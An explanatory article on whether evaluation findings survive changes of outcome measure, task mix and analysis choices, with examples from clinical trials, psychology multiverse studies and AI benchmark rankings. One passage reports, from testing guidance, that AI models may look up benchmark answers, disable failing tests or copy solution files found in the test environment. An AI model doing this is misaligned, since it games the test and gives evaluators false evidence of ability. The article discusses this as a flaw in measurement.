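# Robustness of evaluation findings across outcome measures and tasks

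## What does it mean for a finding to depend on how the outcome was measured?

A finding depends on how the outcome was measured if another reasonable measure, applied to the same patients or the same AI answers, would have led to a different conclusion. To evaluate how well a drug or a computer program works, researchers have to turn what happened into numbers, and there is usually more than one reasonable way to do it. In an antidepressant trial, they can count the patients who recover or average the change in a symptom score. In a test of an AI system, they can count the tasks it finishes or give partial credit for unfinished ones.

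Writers often call a finding "robust" when it does not depend on how the outcome was measured. They also use the word for a finding that holds for tasks or people that nobody tested. A finding can have either property without the other.

### Basic terms

A study's construct is the ability, state or property that the researchers want to learn about, such as reasoning or well-being. NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, from a US body of testing specialists, defines it similarly as the concept or characteristic that a test's designers set out to measure. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so researchers need an outcome measure, which is the procedure that turns what happened into a number or a verdict. That procedure includes a scoring rule, which converts a response into a score. Exact match and partial credit are both scoring rules. Exact match gives full marks to an answer that agrees with the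 reference answer and no marks to any other.

Much of the rest of an outcome measure is how the scores on individual test items are combined. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides the evaluation of a language model (an AI system that produces text) into selecting the items, scoring the model on each one, and aggregating the scores. Selecting items is a choice of tasks, while scoring and aggregation are part of the outcome measure. Two teams can therefore score every answer identically and still publish different numbers if one takes an average and the other divides by cost.

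A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats the models as test takers, much as in a school exam, and argues that a score means something only through an inference to the construct behind it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. One of their examples is GSM8K, where the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems and the scoring rule is exact match. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact match at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else, so the published conclusions from those benchmarks rest on a single strict rule. Partial credit appeared in 20.9%, almost always alongside another rule.

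The estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate, including which outcome the researchers mean. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that every quantitative study must state this quantity in terms that do not depend on any statistical model. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline for drug regulation, gives a more precise definition. An estimand specifies the treatments under comparison, the patients, the variable measured for each patient, the summary across patients, and how to handle events such as a patient stopping the drug. Changing the variable therefore changes the estimand, so ICH reserves the term "sensitivity analysis" for analyses that target the same estimand under different assumptions. Results from two outcome measures can differ and still both be correct, because they may estimate different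 quantities.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when researchers repeat it. The testing standards in AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014) count variation between qualified raters as error. They also count variation between versions of a test, if the tasks are sampled from a domain of similar ones. Researchers need to establish reliability first, because if a ranking would change when they reran the same measure, a change under a different measure is little evidence that the finding depends on the measure. Public AI rankings often have this problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resamples the results of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, to give an 80% interval for each model's rank. The intervals for the two leading models both run from first place to sixth, and 13 models share the leading tier.

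A finding is robust if it stays substantially the same under a stated set of reasonable alternatives. Researchers must decide for each study which alternatives are reasonable and how much change still counts as "the same". Some run every reasonable combination of choices, which is called multiverse analysis, but they still have to decide which choices are reasonable.

### Two systems on the same tasks

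Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each attempt the same 100 tasks once. A solves 60 and earns 0.2 points on each of its 40 failures. B solves 50 and earns 0.7 points on each of its 50 failures. Each attempt costs $3 with A and $2 with B.

| Outcome measure | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 60 | 50 | A |
| Mean credit (out of 100) | 60 + 40 × 0.2 = 68 | 50 + 50 × 0.7 = 85 | B |
| Cost per solved task | 300 / 60 = 5 dollars | 200 / 50 = 4 dollars | B |

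The systems and their answers are the same in every row. "Which did better?" has no answer until somebody names the measure.

Whether A or B scores higher depends on *w*, the weight an evaluator gives partial credit, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (count it in full). A scores 60 + 8*w* and B scores 50 + 35*w*, so they tie at *w* = 10/27, or about 0.37. Anyone who gives partial credit less weight than that should prefer A.

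Cost can enter in the same way. If the score is the success rate minus λ times the dollars per attempt, A gets 0.60 − 3λ and B gets 0.50 − 2λ. B overtakes A once λ passes 0.10, meaning that a dollar per attempt counts for more than ten percentage points of success. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) applies this calculation to results from tau2-bench, in which AI agents handle simulated customer-service conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first of four configurations when cost had little weight, and o4-mini overtook it once a dollar per attempt counted for about five percentage points of success. The differences in success rate were too small for the data to show which configuration was better in any of the six pairs, so this switching point is approximate.

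*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) found a disagreement at least as sharp as the invented one. Pall asked twelve language models 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and marked the same answers twice, once by strict string matching and once using another language model, unrelated to the twelve, as a judge. Under strict matching, a model that writes "19,000 crore" scores zero if the reference answer is "Rs. 19,000 crore". The correlation between the two rankings of the models was −0.27, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). With only twelve models, that is statistically indistinguishable from no correlation. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first under strict matching and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first under the judge, and only one model had the same rank under both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B ranked last under strict matching, but the judge accepted 93.9%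 of its answers that strict matching had marked wrong.

Pall tested whether the two rules disagree because wordy answers fail a string match, but this explanation did not hold up after adjustment for task type and model. The models also ran under different limits on answer length, which may account for some of the disagreement. Pall does not declare either rule correct. Strict matching suits someone whose software will break on a stray currency symbol, but it is a poor measure of whether the model worked out the dividend.

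### Three separate questions

We can ask three questions about the table: whether A still leads on another measure, whether any of the measures captures what we care about, and whether the result holds on other tasks.

Rescoring the existing answers is enough to show that A's lead does not hold across all three measures. A is ahead on tasks solved but behind on the other two.

Rescoring cannot show whether a measure captures what matters. That is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. The number of tasks solved suits a buyer who has no use for unfinished work, while mean credit suits a buyer whose staff will complete the rest, provided that 0.7 of a point means most of the labour is saved. Cost per solved task leaves out the cost of finding out which attempts failed. If checking costs 3 dollars per attempt,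 both systems come to 10 dollars per solved task with checking included, and if it costs more, A is cheaper.

Whether a finding holds on other tasks depends largely on how different those tasks are. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two systems can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider universe, because the wider claim is also uncertain about which questions happened to be in the test. A led by ten tasks on these 100, but the claim that it leads on similar tasks is much weaker. If the two systems' successes are unrelated from task to task, the 95% interval for that wider lead runs from about −4 to 24 points.

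Changing the kind of task can even reverse the finding. Suppose 60 of the tasks are short and 40 are long. A solves 50 of the short ones but only 10 of the long ones, while B solves half of each. The totals are still 60 for A and 50 for B, but on a workload of long tasks B would solve twice as many as A.

A finding can hold up when the mix of tasks changes but not when the outcome measure does. AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded attempts by four AI agents at tasks on websites, has verdicts from human experts and from automatic judges. When Huang reweighted three groups of tasks to count equally, every agent's score fell but the ranking did not change, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (down from 0.339 to 0.300) ahead of GPT-4o (down from 0.328 to 0.276). When GPT-4o-mini's verdicts replaced the experts', GPT-4o came first. Reweighting is a mild test, since the agents had already attempted all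 of those tasks.

When a model cheats, a finding can hold on every outcome measure and still be worthless. In guidance for AI testers, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models may look up a benchmark's answers online, disable tests that their code fails, or find solution files left in the test environment. A model that copies 95 of 100 answers from such a file will lead on tasks solved and mean credit, and very likely on cost per solved task. The agreement between these measures is not evidence of the model's ability, because copying improves its results on all of them.

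A sound measure can also give a result that does not hold beyond the test. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. Each answer is a whole number, so different scoring rules should rarely produce different scores, and the problems do require mathematical reasoning. But success on them did not predict success with larger numbers, which the language models of the time struggled with.

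Sometimes a finding fails under a second measure because the second measure is flawed. ICH warns against judging life-saving treatments only by an average over the survivors. A drug that keeps the frailest patients alive can lower the survivors' average physical functioning, so it may show no advantage on that measure even though it saves lives.

### Direction, size, ranking and trend

It also matters what kind of conclusion is supposed to hold when the outcome is measured differently. The conclusion may be about direction (which of two things is better, or whether a treatment helps or harms), size (how large the difference or effect is), ranking (the order of several systems), or trend (change over time).

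The direction of a finding tends to be more robust than its size. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts reanalyse the data behind it. The analysts could vary the whole analysis, including how the variables were defined, so this was a broader test than a change of outcome measure. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. But only 34% of the new effect sizes came within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations, and 57% came within 0.20.

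In the same project, the number of robust claims depended heavily on the definition of "robust". Of the 100 claims, 34 were robust if every analyst had to agree with the original conclusion, and 80 were robust if more than half had to agree.

A ranking puts every pair of systems in order, so changing the outcome measure can reverse some pairs and leave others as they were. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) describes a test of how far language models change the register of their answers when the prompt changes. Its overall score combines several metrics, with weights that the researchers set by judgement. When they combined the metrics in other ways, the same four models stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom, but the order within the top three changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 led under the published weights and Gemma-3-27B led on one of the component metrics alone, with heavily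 overlapping uncertainty intervals. The results therefore support the membership of the top group, but not a claim about which model is first.

Counting reversed pairs also helps separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the tasks. Eight AI coding agents appear on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks that test how well agents make software run faster. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) kept the agents' outputs fixed and changed only the scoring. The two rankings disagreed on 11 of the 28 pairs of agents when both benchmarks used SWE-fficiency's rule, and on 6 when both used GSO's. The scoring rule therefore affects how much the rankings disagree, but the six reversals that remain under GSO's rule must come from the tasks and from how the agents did on them.

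The choice of measure is one thing that can affect whether a trend appears. Suppose an earlier version of system B also solved 50 tasks but earned only 0.2 of a point on each failure. Between the two versions, mean credit rose from 60 to 85 while the number of tasks solved stayed the same. An evaluator using mean credit would report rapid progress, while one counting solved tasks would report none.

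The other danger is that the measure changes over time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) explains that a score depends on the benchmark version, the prompting, the computing budget and the judge as well as on the model, so it can change when the underlying system has not. On tau2-bench, Huang found that counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, instead of scoring single attempts, raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points. An evaluator who switched from scoring single attempts to counting any success in four between two annual reports would show a gain of about that size for systems that had not changed.

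## How do researchers test whether a finding survives other outcome measures?

Researchers rerun the same analysis on the same data with each reasonable outcome measure and report all the results. Choosing the measures is usually harder than running the analyses, and a careless choice can make a finding look more or less robust than it is.

### The procedure

Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give a step-by-step guide for researchers in several disciplines. For outcome measures, the steps come to this:

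1. State the claim, including how far the result may move before it counts as a different result. "The drug reduces depression" is too vague. "Patients on the drug end the trial less depressed than patients on a placebo, by at least 0.2 standard deviations" is a claim that researchers can check on any depression scale.
2. List the defensible outcome measures. A measure is defensible if reviewers would accept it as the only one in the study. Researchers can take the list from published studies, from a panel of experts, or from independent teams that each propose one analysis. They should register it before they see any results, since otherwise they could quietly drop the measures that turn out badly.
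3. Rerun the analysis with each measure and change nothing else.
4. Show every result. An average can hide the fact that two measures point in opposite directions.
5. Find the choice that moves the conclusion, by comparing results that differ only in that choice.

Researchers usually have other choices to make besides the outcome measure. Short and colleagues imagine a study with three ways to measure a variable, two ways to process the data, three statistical models and two ways to fit them. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 possible results, and a traditional paper reports one. In a multiverse analysis, a method introduced in 2016, researchers run all 36 analyses. This can reveal effects of combined choices that changing one choice at a time would miss. For example, switching to a second depression scale might change the result only when the researchers also exclude patients who dropped out.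 Some combinations are indefensible even though each choice is reasonable alone, such as aggressively removing outliers from a small sample and then fitting a complex model. Researchers should leave these out and say why.

### Specification curves and the joint test

A multiverse analysis can produce thousands of results. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed the specification curve as a way to read them, where a "specification" is one complete set of choices. The curve plots the effects from all the specifications in order of size, and a grid underneath marks the choices behind each one. If all the results from one questionnaire sit at one end, a reader can see that the choice of questionnaire affects the result.

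Counting the statistically significant results (by convention, those with a *p*-value below 0.05) can mislead on its own. The specifications all reuse the same people, so their results tend to rise and fall together, and a chance pattern in the data can make many of them significant at once. Simonsohn and colleagues devised a joint test that allows for this. As Short and colleagues describe it, the test checks whether one summary of the whole curve is more extreme than we would expect if the true effect were zero in every specification. The summary can be the median effect, the share of significant results, or the average *z* value (an effect divided by its standard error).

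In a randomised experiment, researchers can work out what to expect if the treatment had no effect by randomly shuffling the labels "treated" and "untreated", rerunning every specification and recording the summary. They repeat this many times, keeping each person's scores together to preserve the overlap between measures. Suppose 30% of the specifications are significant in the real data. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a share of 30% or more, the joint *p*-value is 0.012. Observational studies that adjust for other variables usually need a different form of resampling, but the logic is the same.

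A small joint *p*-value is evidence that the effect is nonzero in at least one specification. It does not identify which ones, and one or two sensitive measures can be enough to produce a small joint *p*-value. A researcher who wants to claim that a treatment works on every outcome measure still has to examine each measure individually.

The share of significant results is also not the probability that the claim is true. Short and colleagues explain that each result in a multiverse is a possibility that follows from defensible choices, and that a result does not become more likely to be correct by appearing more often. How often it appears depends on which measures the researchers include. Suppose three of six outcome measures give significant results, a share of 50%. If the researchers replace one of those three with its five subscales, and each subscale is also significant, the share rises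 to 7 out of 10, or 70%, although they have learned almost nothing new about the treatment.

### When a new measure changes the question

Measures that reviewers would accept may still answer different questions. The ICH guideline on estimands, E9(R1), strictly separates sensitivity analyses from supplementary analyses. A sensitivity analysis keeps the same estimand (the treatment effect being estimated) and might change only the assumptions about patients who dropped out. Supplementary analyses can add to an understanding of the treatment, but ICH gives them a lesser role in interpreting the trial.

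Changing the outcome usually makes an analysis supplementary, because the variable measured for each patient is part of the estimand. For example, a drug that lowers every patient's depression score by three points clearly affects the average score, but it may bring hardly anyone below the threshold for recovery. Finding no effect on recovery would not refute the effect on the average score.

*Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* has an example of each kind of analysis. It re-examines a 2011 study by Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, who found more errors in the reported statistics of psychologists who did not share their data. The original conclusions held in most specifications of a multiverse analysis, but each failed in some. The first conclusion, about numbers that are inconsistent with one another, failed when the analysts used a standard estimate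 of the variance instead of a robust one. The estimand was the same, so this is a failed sensitivity analysis and a reason to doubt the evidence. The second conclusion, about errors serious enough to change whether a result counts as significant, held when the outcome was whether a paper had any such error, but not when the outcome was how many it had. Papers with one error and papers with ten count the same on the first outcome but very differently on the second, so this failure narrows the claim without contradicting it.

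Some swaps of outcome measure keep the same estimand. If two trained raters apply the same depression scale to the same interviews, both are trying to measure the same quantity, and a conclusion that holds for only one rater is doubtful. Whether Pall's two scoring rules share an estimand depends on what researchers want to learn. The rules are two imperfect measures of one quantity if the aim is to learn how often a model gets the right answer, but not if it is to learn how often the output will work in software that needs an exact string. Researchers therefore have to decide on the estimand before they can say what kind of check they have run.

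### Which measures belong together

Measures of the same construct can also differ too much in quality to be pooled. In *A Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) recommend that researchers ask, before running any analyses, whether they have reason to expect two alternatives to give different answers. They focus on three reasons. One alternative may capture the construct better than the other, the two may estimate different effects, or one may be less precise, for instance because it leaves far fewer participants in the analysis.

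If none of these reasons applies, the alternatives are equivalent, and the decision is what Del Giudice and Gangestad call Type E. The choice is arbitrary, so both alternatives belong in the multiverse. If the alternatives are not equivalent and the researchers know which is better justified, the decision is Type N. They should then leave out the worse alternative, or analyse it separately if it answers a question of its own. A decision is Type U if it is uncertain, as when a questionnaire and a behavioural observation may well differ in validity but nobody knows which is better. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend exploring such alternatives separately, because the choice still matters.

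Two popular outcome measures can both be defensible without being equivalent. Short and colleagues give the example of scoring behavioural tasks. When people have to detect a faint signal, some researchers report the proportion of correct responses, while others report *d′*, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate after converting both to *z*-scores. Suppose the signal is present in half the trials. Anna catches 80% of the signals and raises a false alarm on 20% of the other trials, so she is right 80% of the time and her *d′* is 1.68. Ben catches 99% of the signals but raises a false alarm on 45% of the other trials, so he is right 77% of the time and his *d′* is 2.45. Anna scores higher on overall accuracy, but Ben scores higher on *d′* because it corrects for his readiness to report a signal.

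Poor measures do harm even when they measure the right thing, because they shrink the effect. The usual yardstick for a difference between two groups is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the group means and *s* is the pooled standard deviation within the groups. A difference of 5 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 gives *d* = 0.5. Because *d* has no units, researchers can use it to compare results from different scales. But random error in a measure increases *s*, which makes *d* smaller. A measure's reliability is the share of the variance within the groups that is not random error, and the observed effect is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the reliability.

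The choice of outcome measures can make a large difference to a multiverse analysis. Del Giudice and Gangestad discuss a 2019 multiverse analysis by Orben and Przybylski of teenagers' well-being and technology use. Besides the full well-being questionnaires, it included more than 15,000 shortened measures made up of single items or small sets of items. One of the full questionnaires has 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, but Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate the reliability of a single item from it at about 0.14. A true effect of 0.50 would show up as 0.45 on the full questionnaire and 0.19 on one item, and a study using the one item would need nearly six times as many participants to detect it. If most of the analyses in a multiverse use measures like that, the typical result will be close to zero whether or not the effect is real.

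Unsound options can also leave most specifications with at least one flaw. If there are five choices with two options each, and only one option per choice is sound, 1 specification in 32 is sound throughout. With three options per choice, it is 1 in 243.

Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrated the danger with simulated data for 300 people, in which they set the direct effect of inflammation on depression at 0.20 (in standard deviations of depression per standard deviation of inflammation). They then analysed the data as an uncritical researcher might, combining 19 ways of measuring inflammation from four blood markers, 16 sets of adjustment variables and 4 rules for outliers into 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01 and only 27% of the effects were significant, so most readers would have concluded that inflammation had no direct effect on depression.

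Two kinds of bad choice caused this. Many specifications used a single blood marker, which is a weak measure of inflammation. Half of them also adjusted for fatigue, which in the simulation is a consequence of both inflammation and depression. Adjusting for a shared consequence distorts the relationship between its causes, and these specifications tended to give negative effects. The fatigue adjustment did more than the weak markers to pull the median down to zero.

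Del Giudice and Gangestad's own test eliminated about 99% of the specifications. They treated fatigue as a Type U decision and ran two multiverses of six specifications each. All six effects were significant and between 0.14 and 0.16 without adjustment for fatigue, but close to zero with it. Researchers could not tell from the data alone which set was right, because both causal accounts of fatigue predict the same pattern of correlations. But the results do show that the conclusion depends on the role of fatigue and hardly at all on the outlier rule. The simulation varied the measure of the supposed cause and used only one measure of the outcome, although noise in an outcome measure weakens a standardised effect in the same way.

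Researchers who are allowed to exclude measures might exclude the ones that don't support their finding. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that researchers must justify each exclusion with evidence or theory that readers can inspect. That helps only if the justification does not depend on the result. Short and colleagues recommend registering these decisions in advance. They also warn against ranking the alternatives by effect size, since a biased measure can produce a larger effect than a valid one. If the aim is to find out why published studies disagree, they suggest including all the measures those studies used, good and bad.

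### Three large studies

*How to Produce, Identify, and Motivate Robust Psychological Science* argues that we should trust a finding to the extent that it holds up across reasonable alternative analyses, measures, samples and research teams. Few studies vary all four. Of the three studies here, the first two varied the outcome measure and other things, and the third mainly varied the analyst.

Moore and Demeyere (2021), in *Multiverse to inform neurological research*, asked whether stroke patients with visuospatial neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space, do worse than other stroke patients. They had data on 1,113 patients according to the abstract, or 1,159 according to the methods section. They used 16 outcome measures, including ones for daily activities, mood, quality of life and strain on carers. Combining these with 200 ways of selecting patients and 8 ways of defining neglect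 gave 25,600 comparisons, of which 18,898 had at least five patients in each group.

Patients with neglect did worse on average on all 16 measures, so the direction of the finding survived. The size of the difference varied a good deal, and it depended more on the outcome measure than on any other choice. The table gives average values of Cohen's *d* for the 13,736 comparisons with at least 108 patients. Negative values mean that patients with neglect did worse.

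| Choice | Weakest average effect | Strongest average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measure | −0.11 (depression subscale) | −0.46 (daily activities) |
| Side of the brain damage | −0.26 (left only) | −0.31 (all patients) |
| Scoring of the neglect test | −0.27 (standard rule) | −0.33 (stricter rule) |

Neglect seems to affect washing and dressing much more than mood, which is plausible for a disorder of attention. An average over the 16 measures would hide this difference. The agreement in direction is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be from 16 independent measures. Ten of the measures come from a single questionnaire, and two of those ten are totals that include others on the list. Two more measures date from the patients' first stay in hospital, so they describe how ill the patients were at the start rather than how well they recovered.

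Overall, 33.9% of the comparisons were significant, but this share means little because it varied widely with sample size. It was 12.1% among comparisons with fewer than 100 patients and 100% among those with more than 500. A selection rule that leaves few patients will therefore lower the share even if neglect harms the remaining patients just as much.

Moore and Demeyere also built a null curve by assigning patients to the two groups at random. In this curve, 17.0% of the comparisons were significant, where 5% would be normal for unrelated tests. This is probably because the comparisons share so many patients and outcomes that one unlucky shuffle affects thousands of them. A joint test therefore needs many shuffles, but Moore and Demeyere used only one. They report that 99.9% of the significant results fell below the null curve's lower quartile, at −0.24, and conclude that the finding is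 highly robust. This test is weaker than it sounds, because with about 500 patients at most on any outcome, an effect has to be roughly 0.2 or larger to be significant. The 99.9% figure mainly shows that nearly all the significant results pointed the same way. The consistent direction across measures is better evidence of robustness.

Halladay, Visontay and colleagues (2024) found a less reassuring result in *Across the multiverse*, a study of drinking and emotional problems in 6,639 Australian adolescents. They measured emotional problems with four questionnaires, on general distress, emotional symptoms, depression and anxiety, and used each both as a score and as a yes-or-no cut-off, which made eight measures. Because it is unclear whether drinking leads to emotional problems or the reverse, they ran two multiverses, one with emotional problems as the outcome (4,096 specifications) and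 one with drinking as the outcome (3,584), for a total of 7,680. The specifications also differed in the measure of drinking, the adjustment variables, the handling of missing data, and whether the supposed cause came from the same survey as the outcome or from one a year earlier.

With emotional problems as the outcome, 38% of the specifications linked drinking to significantly more problems and 7% linked it to significantly fewer. The results clearly depended on the questionnaire. Measures that focus on depression gave larger positive effects than those that focus on anxiety. On the emotional-symptoms questionnaire, more specifications linked drinking to significantly fewer problems (23% to 25%) than to significantly more (13% to 17%). A team that had used only that questionnaire could have reported that teenagers who drink have fewer emotional problems. The results were similar whether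 the researchers used the score or the cut-off.

Halladay and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in effects was associated with the choice of each measure. The choice of measure for emotional problems accounted for 16% of the variation when emotional problems were the outcome and 25% when they were the predictor. The choice of drinking measure accounted for 15% when drinking was the predictor but only 4% when it was the outcome. In the same teenagers, then, changing the outcome measure mattered for emotional problems but barely mattered for drinking, and researchers had to test both to find this out.

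When emotional problems were the outcome, timing accounted for 30% of the variation, more than the outcome measure did. With little or no adjustment for other variables, 98% of the specifications showed a significant positive link between drinking and emotional problems in the same survey, but only 24% showed one when the drinking came a year earlier. By ICH's standard these are different estimands, because the claim that two problems occur together is separate from the claim that one predicts the other a year later. The adjustment variables raise a similar difficulty. Adjusting for conduct problems, ADHD symptoms and smoking removed much of the link, but Halladay and colleagues acknowledge that this may be over-adjustment if these belong to the same broader problems the study is about. The 7,680 specifications therefore cover several questions, and a single verdict on all of them would not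 mean much.

Aczel and colleagues' reanalysis of 100 social-science claims did not vary the outcome systematically. The analysts made their own choices, and other researchers then judged whether these were acceptable. Each analyst had two tasks. In the first, they could run any analyses they liked but had to reach one conclusion, and the 74% agreement with the original studies comes from this task. In the second, they produced a single effect size for comparison, and 34% of these were within 0.05 of the original, a narrow margin equal to half a point on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. All the new estimates fell within this margin in only 5 of the 95 studies with a usable original effect size.

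For the second task, the organisers sometimes told the analysts which data or measure to use, to make the two effect sizes comparable. Much of the disagreement about size must therefore come from other choices, such as the statistical model. The new effects tended to be smaller than the published ones, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave larger effects, although the analysts could also have favoured analyses that gave smaller ones. Lack of skill does not seem to explain the differences, since analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly departed from the original results about as often as the others.

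The design of the original studies seems to have mattered more. All the analysts upheld the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments, but for less than a third of the observational studies, where there are usually more variables to choose from. The figures of 34% and 74% reflect the combined effect of all the analysts' choices, so we cannot tell from them how often changing the outcome measure alone would overturn a finding. That rate could be lower, since only one choice would change, or higher, since the analysts had read the original papers and may often have kept the original outcome.

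## Why should agreement between different measures raise confidence?

If several different measures support the same finding, it would be an odd coincidence for all of them to be wrong in the same way. The physicist Jean Perrin used this reasoning in the early twentieth century to argue that atoms exist. Thirteen different methods gave about the same value for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, and their agreement was hard to explain if there were no molecules. Philosophers call this a robustness argument. It is often persuasive, but its assumptions can fail without anyone noticing.

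### The steps of the argument

1. Several measures agree on a finding.
2. The measures could go wrong in different ways, so no single fault would mislead all of them.
3. If the finding were an artefact, meaning a product of how researchers measured it, agreement would therefore be unlikely.
4. If the finding is real, agreement is what we would expect.
5. So the agreement is evidence that the finding is real.

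Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, gives an everyday example. Someone steps on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, and they all read 300 pounds. Any of the scales could be faulty, but there is no reason to think they share a fault, so it would be remarkable if they were all wrong by the same amount. If the person weighs 300 pounds, the agreement is unsurprising, because the same weight causes every reading. The argument would fail if the person wore a heavy coat, because the coat would add the same amount to every reading.

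Agreement between different measures is evidence that a finding is real, but how likely it is to be real also depends on how plausible it was before anyone measured it.

### Agreement among models and among measurements

The biologist Richard Levins made the argument famous, but he applied it to theoretical models. No model of an ecosystem can include every detail, so all of them contain false simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if the models all lead to a similar result, it probably comes from the shared assumption and not from any one simplification.

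Levins's main example is the claim that species evolve to live in a wider range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. Three models support this claim. One allows two kinds of environment, another allows a continuous range of environments, and a third adds simple genetics.

Levins also describes a case in which agreement misleads. Two models imply that species with a higher growth rate have smaller populations on average. Levins traced both results to the same unintended feature of the equations, which is that a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. This may not be true of real species. The result can also reverse if the model includes deaths from predators. If they kill a share *p* of the population per unit of time, the population settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), where *K* is the number the habitat can support and *r* is the growth rate, so a higher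 *r* means a larger population.

Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) extended the idea to measurements, experiments and the senses. For example, we trust that a table is real partly because we can both see and feel it. Wimsatt uses "robustness" so broadly that Calcott's *Wimsatt and the robustness family* (2011) distinguishes three types.

Wimsatt's case for having several routes to a conclusion is partly arithmetical. Suppose each step of reasoning has a 10% chance of error. A chain of ten steps is free of error only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. But if three separate one-step routes lead to the same conclusion, and their errors are independent, all three fail only 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time.

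The argument is weaker for models than for measurements. As Harris points out, a person's weight causes the readings on the scales, but nothing in an ecosystem causes a theorist's equations to have a particular solution. The truth of a result therefore does not explain why several models, all with false assumptions, agree on it. Using step 4 for models requires a separate reason to think that these models would give the right answer.

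Wimsatt describes a case in which models largely agreed but shared unrealistic assumptions. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection favours some groups of organisms over others. Almost all of them implied that group selection would rarely matter in nature. Then Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles in the laboratory and found that it could overpower selection among individuals. Wade found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which weakens group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five. The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so their differing opinions did not prevent them from making the same errors.

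Outcome measures are usually more like the scales, because a patient's depression affects both the patient's questionnaire answers and what a clinician observes. A multiverse analysis that varies only the statistical model is closer to Levins's case, because all its results come from the same data and differ only in their assumptions.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose a finding has a probability of 0.5 of being real before anyone measures it. Each measure shows the effect with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.3 if it is not. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the effect is real after one positive result:

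0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73

If three measures err independently, we can multiply their probabilities. All three are positive with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if the effect is real and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it is not:

0.5 × 0.512 / (0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.027) = 0.256 / 0.2695 = 0.95

Now suppose that a shared source of error makes the three measures move together 60% of the time. On those occasions they amount to a single measure, and the rest of the time they are independent. The probability of three positives becomes:

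- 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.512 = 0.685 if the effect is real
- 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.027 = 0.191 if it is not

The probability that the effect is real is then 0.685 / (0.685 + 0.191) = 0.78. The prior cancels because it is 0.5 on both sides. The two extra measures raised the probability only from 0.73 to 0.78.

The likelihood ratio makes such cases easier to compare. It is the probability of the results if the effect is real, divided by their probability if it is not. One positive result has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.3 ≈ 2.7, and the ratios of independent results multiply.

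| How often the measures move together | Likelihood ratio of three positives | Probability that the effect is real |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 19.0 | 0.95 |
| 10% of the time | 10.0 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 5.5 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| Always | 2.7 | 0.73 |

Even a little shared error makes agreement much weaker evidence. If the measures move together just 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls by almost half. Three independent measures would rarely all give a false positive, so an occasional shared error soon becomes the most common cause of false agreement.

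Adding more measures of the same kind does not solve the problem. If ten measures move together 60% of the time and all ten are positive, the probability that the effect is real is 0.74, which is lower than with three. Ten independent measures would all detect a real effect only 11% of the time, so when all ten agree, they are most likely moving together.

The starting probability matters too. If the finding started with a 1% chance of being real, three independent positive results would raise that to only 16%.

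### How different do the measures have to be?

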